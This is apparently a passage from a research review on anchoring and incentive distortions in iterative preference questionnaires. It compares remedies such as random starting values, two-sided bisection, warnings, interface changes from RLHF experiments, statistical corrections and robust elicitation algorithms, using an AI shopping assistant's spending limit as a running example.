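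A 2018 experiment by Brown and Healy shows why the two distortions should be measured separately. Participants chose between a safe and a risky option, and the researchers compared their choices in row 14 of a 20-row list, with about 60 people in each condition. People switched between the options later when they were paid for one random row than when only row 14 counted, so the payment rule affected their answers. Seeing the whole list seemed to make people switch earlier than seeing row 14 alone, although this difference narrowly missed significance. The two effects almost cancelled out, so a researcher who only compared the usual list with a single question would have concluded that the list didn't distort answers.

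When each row appeared on its own screen in random order, the payment rule no longer made a difference. Brown and Healy introduced the separate screens and the random order together, so it isn't clear which change helped. People's choices also contradicted one another more often on separate screens than in the list. Healy thinks the list had made people look more consistent than they were.

Checking whether paying for one random question keeps answers truthful usually requires comparing separate groups of people. In *Validated RIS*, Calford and Chakraborty (2025) propose a way to check this within the same person, without changing the main design of the experiment.

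### A study with a shopping assistant

An experiment on AI behaviour could vary the starting value and the reason to lie at the same time. Each participant would set up an assistant that makes real purchases for them with money from the study. It would find their spending limit by bisection, starting at either 10 or 70 dollars.

Before the questions, everyone would read about two rules. Under the first, the assistant uses the participant's own limit. Under the second, it uses the average of that limit and two others, both fixed by the researchers at 20 dollars. A random draw then decides which rule applies for each participant. Everyone reads about the 20 dollars, so any anchoring on that number should affect both groups.

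A participant who wants a limit of 40 can simply answer honestly under the first rule. Under the second, honest answers lead to a limit of 26.67, while a claim of 80 leads to exactly 40. If people have an average limit of 40 and an anchoring weight of 0.3, and overstate their limits by 15 dollars when it pays, the recorded limits would be:

| Rule | Start at 10 | Start at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Own limit | 31 | 49 |
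| Average of three limits | 46 | 64 |

The difference between the columns measures anchoring, and the difference between the rows measures the response to the incentive. Because assignment to both rows and columns is random, the researchers don't have to assume a particular distribution of limits or that the first answers are honest.

The anchoring weight should come from the top row, because exaggeration can magnify the effect of anchoring. If anchored participants worked out their best claim, someone who now wanted 31 dollars would claim 53, and someone who wanted 49 would claim the maximum of 100. The difference produced by the starting values would grow from 18 dollars to 47. People who want less than 20 dollars would have a reason to understate their limits, so the assistant should offer products for which such low limits are rare.

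The researchers could give everyone a calculator that shows the limit each claim would produce, so that mistakes aren't counted as lies. A week later, they could also ask participants to approve or refuse real purchases themselves, at prices drawn in advance. If both rule groups approve the same purchases, the extra 15 dollars was probably misreporting. If the second group also approves more expensive purchases than the first, reading about the shared limit may have changed what they want.

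With the same spread of limits as before, about 80 participants would give the study a good chance of detecting both effects. Testing whether a reason to lie halves anchoring would take about 620 participants.

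## Questionnaire designs and corrections that reduce anchoring

Under the Herriges–Shogren formula, the error in one person's result is the anchoring weight times the distance between the starting value and the true threshold. A designer can start closer to the threshold, try to lower the weight, or correct the error afterwards. Remedies for lying, such as Prince's sealed envelope and the median, reward honesty but don't reduce or correct this error. An anchored user's honest answers still lead to 49 dollars instead of 40.

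### Choosing where to start

Random starting values are a common precaution in surveys, but they improve only the group result, and only if they are balanced around the true average. If an assistant drew starting values evenly from 0 to 100 dollars for users whose average limit is 40, the values would average 50 and the group's average answer would end at 43.

Researchers can also correct the average when the starting values aren't balanced. If groups that start at $10 and $70 end at averages of $31 and $49, each extra dollar at the start adds 30 cents to the final answer. At that rate, people who started at $40 would also end at $40, so $40 is the estimate of the true average. The calculation assumes that anchoring is the only distortion.

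For a single user, a random start usually increases the error. With a limit of 40 dollars and a random start between 0 and 100 dollars, the result is off by 7.80 dollars on average, compared with 3 dollars when the start is always 50.

Burone and Leitner recommend starting close to the expected median. Before their Spanish survey, they asked 500 other people, in an open question, how much spending they would give up for perfect health. They set the three starting values at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the answers. An assistant could use a similar pilot, or start near what the user has spent on similar purchases. Neither approach helps much with unusual users. For example, someone with a limit of 90 who starts at 40 would end at 75.

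They also advise adding an open question at the end, because influences other than willingness to pay seemed to affect the yes/no answers. This doesn't remove anchoring, though, since the anchoring weights of 0.30 to 0.42 in their survey come from the open answers.

### Letting people state a range first

*A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations* (Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann, 2024) lets respondents set the starting value indirectly. Each person first names the lowest and highest inflation they think possible over the next year. If they say 0% and 20%, the first question asks whether inflation is more likely to be between 0% and 10% or between 10% and 20%. Bisection continues until the range is at most 1.5 percentage points wide, which gives the person's median expectation. Two more rounds find the quartiles.

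The researchers compared this with a standard format in which people spread probabilities over fixed brackets. They surveyed 811 people in the UK in 2023 and 4,018 in the US in 2024. In the UK, average expected inflation was 6.2% with the new method and 5.1% with the fixed brackets. A third group, whose brackets were centred on each person's own forecast, averaged 6.3%. This suggests that the fixed brackets pulled answers down, although the researchers did not test this by randomising a starting value.

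The new method took no longer, despite having more screens. In the US it took 167 seconds on average, compared with 183 for the brackets, and people found the two equally difficult. Its results also correlated better with the forecasts people had typed in earlier, at 0.75 compared with 0.20. But people may have tried to be consistent with a number they had just given, which would also be a form of anchoring.

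These surveys measured beliefs about inflation, not preferences. For a spending limit, a user might say "somewhere between 30 and 60 dollars". The first question would then use 45 dollars, and with a weight of 0.3 the user would end at 41.50. Five yes/no answers would narrow the range to 94 cents, so giving the two extra numbers would take about as much effort as it saves.

The range has to contain the true limit, because plain bisection can't search outside it. A cautious user who says "between 0 and 100" avoids that problem, but the questions still start at 50. Kieren and colleagues also suggest a "cannot say" option for when the two choices seem equally likely.

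### Approaching from both sides

Jiang and Wang (2018), in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*, tried to cancel anchoring within one person's answers. Their questionnaire was about a warehouse robot that can either pick up an item itself, and perhaps drop it, or call a human worker at a known cost. They wanted the robot to decide as the worker would.

The program starts with a case where the person clearly prefers one option, and changes the robot's success rate until the person likes both equally. It then jumps to a case where the person prefers the other option, and changes the rate from that side until the person again likes both equally. If people stop too soon in both directions, the average of the two success rates where they stopped should be closer to the rate at which they really like both equally.

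The analysis used results from twelve graduate students, who each answered questions for about an hour and a half. Jiang and Wang report that the resulting model predicted the students' choices about as well as their own repeated answers did. They didn't compare averaging with a one-sided approach, so the study doesn't show how much averaging reduced the anchoring.

The anchoring formula suggests that averaging two runs only moves the anchor to the midpoint between their starts, and it requires twice as many questions as a single run. A user with a limit of 60 would end at 45 from a start of 10, and at 63 from a start of 70. The average is 54, the same result a single run from 40 would give.

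The gap between the runs is more useful than their average because it gives this user's own anchoring weight. The answers differ by 18 dollars and the starting points by 60, so the weight is 18/60 = 0.3. The assistant can then calculate the user's limit as (54 − 0.3 × 40)/0.7 = 60 dollars. No other remedy in the survey literature discussed here measures the weight for one person.

The calculation fails if the user remembers the first run and settles on 45 again to be consistent. The gap would then be zero, and the assistant would conclude that this user doesn't anchor and that 45 is correct.

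### Unrelated questions and practice

Unrelated questions might help people forget earlier numbers. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, put three "memory-cleansing" puzzles between two blocks of questions about hospital policy. In one, participants had to work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Every participant got the puzzles, so the experiment can't show whether they worked. These puzzles would also be a poor choice for a questionnaire about spending, because they are full of numbers.

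An assistant could instead alternate between topics, such as by following a question about 70 dollars with one about delivery times. Putting one unrelated question between each pair would lengthen a series of seven questions to 13. This may not be enough, because in the experiments with unpleasant noises, the first payment people heard still influenced them after they had listened to other noises and considered other payments.

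Practice rounds address a different cause, people's unfamiliarity with the task. In 2008, Bateman, Burgess and colleagues tested a "learning design" in a contingent valuation survey. People valued several goods in turn, answering a yes/no question and a follow-up about each. The mismatch between first and follow-up answers, which researchers often attribute to anchoring, faded as people gained experience.

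Repetition didn't help in the noise experiments, possibly because participants kept pricing the same kind of noise and their first price became a precedent. Practising on a different good teaches people how the questions work without setting that precedent. An assistant might give the user a practice question about how long to wait for a delivery before asking about money. A full practice round doubles the number of questions, so it makes more sense for an important setting than for a minor one, such as a limit on printer ink.

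### Why warnings depend on the first number

Some cheap-talk scripts warn people that they tend to overstate what they would pay. Aadland, Caplan and Phillips (2005), in *A Bayesian Examination of Anchoring Bias and Cheap Talk*, cite one study in which a long warning removed the overstatement, and others in which shorter warnings had no effect or increased it. They explain these mixed results by proposing that a warning can also change how strongly people anchor.

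Suppose a user's true limit is 40 dollars, but in a hypothetical questionnaire they think it is 50. A warning that people overstate by about 10 dollars brings them back to 40. Suppose it also makes them more sceptical of the first number, so that its weight falls from 0.3 to 0.2:

| | Start at 10 | Start at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 38 | 56 |
| Warning | 34 | 46 |
| Apparent effect | −4 | −10 |

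The user subtracted 10 dollars in both cases, but the warning seems to work much better with the high start. With the low start, the warning increases the error from 2 dollars to 6, because without it the user's overstatement and the pull of the low number almost cancel out.

The interaction depends on the assumption that warnings weaken anchoring. If the weight stayed at 0.3, the apparent effect would be −7 dollars from either starting point.

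Aadland and colleagues tested their prediction on students at the University of Wyoming, who had $10 they could invest in a group project. The students first guessed how much they would invest, then answered a yes/no question about a random amount between $1 and $9. The main comparison covers 153 students whose investments were hypothetical. Just over half of them read beforehand that people typically overstate their willingness to invest by about $2.

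When the amount was at least as high as a student's own guess, the warning made students about 9 percentage points less likely to say yes. For lower amounts, it seemed to make them about 7 points more likely to say yes, but that estimate was not significant. This pattern fits the theory, but only 49 students faced a lower amount, and the published standard errors imply that the difference between the two effects falls just short of significance. The full sample also showed no clear sign that students had overstated anything to begin with.

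The warning was about overstating, not anchoring, and the "$2" in it could itself act as an anchor. A shopping assistant could avoid adding a new number by saying "The amounts I mention are only examples", but users may still treat 70 dollars as a recommendation.

### Changing the interface

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes three ways to change how people answer. Its experiments didn't measure anchoring, but they show what an interface can and can't do.

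Participants watched a vehicle cross a grid. It lost a point for every move, gained a point for every coin and earned 50 points for reaching its goal. Participants then compared two short paths. People can judge a path by the points the vehicle collects along it, or by how far the vehicle's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that picks up coins while driving away from its goal gains points but makes poor decisions. Many algorithms assume that people judge by points, and they learn the wrong goals if people judge by decisions instead.

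The researchers tried to move people towards one standard or the other. In the first experiment, they showed the relevant score next to each path. In the second, they taught people to calculate it. In the third, they changed only the wording of the question, trying "Which path reflects better decision-making?" as well as the version about immediate outcomes.

| Change | People per group | Shift towards points | Shift towards decision quality |
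|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

Displaying the score is impractical outside the laboratory, because it requires knowing the goals that the algorithm is meant to learn. Training is feasible but tiring. People who learned to calculate decision quality and then had to learn a new task reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points. Rewording the question is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the task with an element of chance, one reworded question moved answers significantly towards a standard it wasn't meant to promote.

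The significance tests compared individual answers, but each group had only nine or ten people, who each gave dozens of answers. The evidence for training and rewording is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest.

When a user sets a spending limit, the assistant could show what it would have bought last month under a given limit. Users could then judge the purchases instead of an abstract amount, which might make them less dependent on the starting value. But the listed prices could become new anchors. An experiment would have to randomise both the first question and the purchases shown.

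### Are people adapting to the algorithm?

These changes make answers easier for an algorithm to interpret, but they may also teach people to want what the algorithm can represent. The researchers reply that the changes affect how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

That defence works well in their experiments. Participants had learned the scoring rules in advance, so the researchers could check whether the algorithm learned the right goals. It usually learned them better from the altered answers. The exception was training people to count points, which led to comparatively poor results even though people followed the instructions.

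The defence is weaker when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a hospital trains staff to compare heart transplant policies only by life years gained. Their answers will fit a simple formula better, but this doesn't show that they have stopped caring about fairness. They may have had no way to express it in the questionnaire. In the experiments, too, untrained participants' answers fitted decision quality better than points, so training people to count points moved them away from how they naturally judged.

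Every question has some wording and the algorithm will interpret the answers in some way, so leaving the interface alone doesn't avoid the problem. It helps to distinguish instructions that explain the question from instructions that decide the answer. For example, "Imagine that you can't return the item" clarifies a question about a spending limit, while "Consider only the price" excludes other reasons the user may have. One check would be to let people describe what they want in their own words and see whether they still approve of the assistant's behaviour a week later.

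### Correcting the answers afterwards

The simplest correction solves the anchoring formula for the user's limit. If a user starts at 70 dollars and ends at 49, and the anchoring weight is 0.3, the estimated limit is (49 − 0.3 × 70)/0.7 = 40 dollars. Burone and Leitner found only one earlier study that corrected for starting-point bias, published by Liou in 2015, and it used this approach. The correction needs no extra questions, but it requires a good estimate of the weight and magnifies other errors, since dividing by 0.7 turns an error of 5 dollars in the final answer into one of about 7.

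In the 2000s, the economists Flachaire and Hollard used the idea of coherent arbitrariness to build a model that gives each respondent a range of acceptable values instead of a single threshold. The starting value then mainly influences where in this range a person settles. But the model estimates these ranges from many people's answers, so one user's seven answers would not be enough to apply it.

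Burone and Leitner propose two ways to estimate what each person would have answered if given a different starting value. They too avoid claiming to recover a true value.

The first correction matches people by rank. Suppose a user who started at 70 dollars ended at 49, and half of the others with the same start ended lower. The user's corrected answer for a start of 10 is then the median final answer of the group that started at 10, which is 31. This method needs no formula for anchoring, but it needs a large group for each starting value. It also assumes that the starting value doesn't change people's order, which can fail when some people anchor more than others. For example, a user with a limit of 50 who ignores the starting value always ends at 50. A user with a limit of 40 who gives the starting value a weight of 0.6 ends at 22 from a start of 10 and at 58 from a start of 70, so the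 order of the two users reverses.

The second correction uses a statistical model to predict each person's answer from their starting value, health, spending, education and other characteristics. In this model, a high starting value can have less effect on university graduates, for instance, than on other people.

Burone and Leitner used both corrections to rank people by well-being, measured as a person's monthly spending minus the amount they would give up for perfect health. Someone who spends 1,200 euros and would give up 300 scores 900 and ranks below someone who scores 950. If a lower starting value had led the first person to answer 200 instead, they would have scored 1,000 and ranked higher.

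The researchers compared the original ranking with two others. One used each person's lowest score under any of the three starting values. The other ranked one person above another only if they were ahead under all three. The table shows how many pairs changed places. "Similar spending" compares people within the same tenth of the sample by monthly spending:

| Correction and ranking | All pairs | Similar spending |
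|---|---|---|
| Matching by rank, lowest score | 7.6% | 7–12% |
| Matching by rank, all three starts | 2.3% | 3–7% |
| Statistical model, lowest score | 6.2% | 13–34% |
| Statistical model, all three starts | 3.2% | 7–15% |

Few pairs of people switched order overall, because large differences in spending usually outweigh the effect of the starting value. The starting value mattered more among people with similar spending.

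The high figures for the statistical model warrant some caution because the model explains only about 15% of the variation in people's answers. It therefore predicts nearly the same value for people with similar characteristics, and a small correction can reverse their order. Requiring one person to be ahead under all three starts is safer, but it leaves some pairs unranked. With the statistical model, these made up 6% of all pairs and up to 34% of pairs with similar spending.

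### Algorithms that allow for distorted answers

An algorithm can also choose a result that is acceptable even if some answers are wrong. Johnston and colleagues tested such a method on policies for allocating intensive care beds to COVID-19 patients. The method assumes that people value a policy by a weighted sum of its features, such as life years saved and survival in different age groups.

If a person prefers policy A to policy B, an exact method rules out all weights that would make B better. The robust method also keeps weights that make B only slightly better. It limits the total size of these discrepancies, and the limit rises from about 0.18 after one question to 0.57 after ten. It then recommends the policy with the best worst-case score under the remaining weights, and chooses its questions to make that score as high as possible.

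The final analysis covered 193 online participants. Each answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random, in two blocks whose order was randomised, with the puzzles in between. At the end, participants compared the two policies recommended based on their answers. Of the 155 who preferred one, 94 chose the robust method's recommendation and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The questionnaire took six and a half minutes on average, so the method was practical for participants.

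The method may still fail under anchoring. It assumes that errors are independent, so its limit grows only with the square root of the number of questions, but anchoring tends to push answers in the same direction. If anchoring caused a discrepancy of 0.05 in every answer, the total after ten questions would be 0.5, just within the limit. After 20 questions, the total would be 1.0 and the limit only 0.81, so the method could rule out the person's true weights.

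Johnston and colleagues found no significant difference between people who answered the robust questions first and those who answered the random ones first. But each group had fewer than 100 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. As in the transplant and cancer studies, the final comparison can't reveal anchoring, because it came straight after the other questions.

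A much larger experiment tested whether an algorithm's choice of question order affects the answers. In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) developed a method that asks the most informative questions first and predicts the answers to the rest. They tested it on 33 questions in a survey of Facebook users. About 4,200 people got the questions in the algorithm's order, a similar number in a random order, and a similar number in an order designed by a survey expert.

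Both the algorithm's and the expert's question orders shifted the average answers to some questions compared with the random order, but by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations. If spending limits had a standard deviation of 20 dollars, a shift of that size would be 6 dollars, while the 18-dollar gap between users who start at 10 dollars and users who start at 70 would be 0.9 standard deviations.

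This result is reassuring about question order, but it provides little evidence about iterative questionnaires. The algorithm's order was the same for everyone and didn't depend on earlier answers. The questions were about people's experiences with Facebook and didn't use a series of amounts to close in on a threshold.

The algorithm's order also made more people drop out. Three of its first four questions were among the five that people skipped most often, perhaps because they were controversial. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting an expert rearrange the questions, or occasionally asking a random question, if order effects turn out to be larger.

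### Comparing the remedies

In the table, "AI behaviour" means a questionnaire about how an AI system or robot should act.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Who it helps | Tested on AI behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | Bias in the average, if balanced or corrected | Errors in each person's result | Groups | No |
| Starting near the expected median | Large errors for typical people | Errors for unusual people | Both | No |
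| Stating a range first | Dependence on the designer's number | The pull of the range's midpoint | Both | No |
| Approaching from both sides | Part of the pull; can reveal a person's weight | Memory of the first run | One person | Used for a robot, but its effect not measured |
| Unrelated questions | Possibly memory of earlier numbers | Anchors that last | Both, if it works | No |
| Practice rounds | Unfamiliarity with the questions | Precedents set by earlier answers | Both | No |
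| Warnings | Overstatement, in some studies | Effects that vary with the first number | Unclear | No |
| Showing information, training or rewording | Mismatch between answers and the algorithm's assumptions | Anchoring; a risk of steering people | Both | Yes, but not for anchoring |
| Running the formula backwards | The average pull | Differences in how much people anchor | Mainly groups | No |
| Flachaire and Hollard's range model | The assumption of one exact threshold | Which value in the range to use | Groups | No |
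| Matching by rank or a statistical model | Comparisons between people with different starts | Which starting value is right | Groups | No |
| Robust method | Small, independent errors | Errors in a common direction | One person | No |
| Changing the question order | Some order effects | The pull of numbers within a series | Groups | No |
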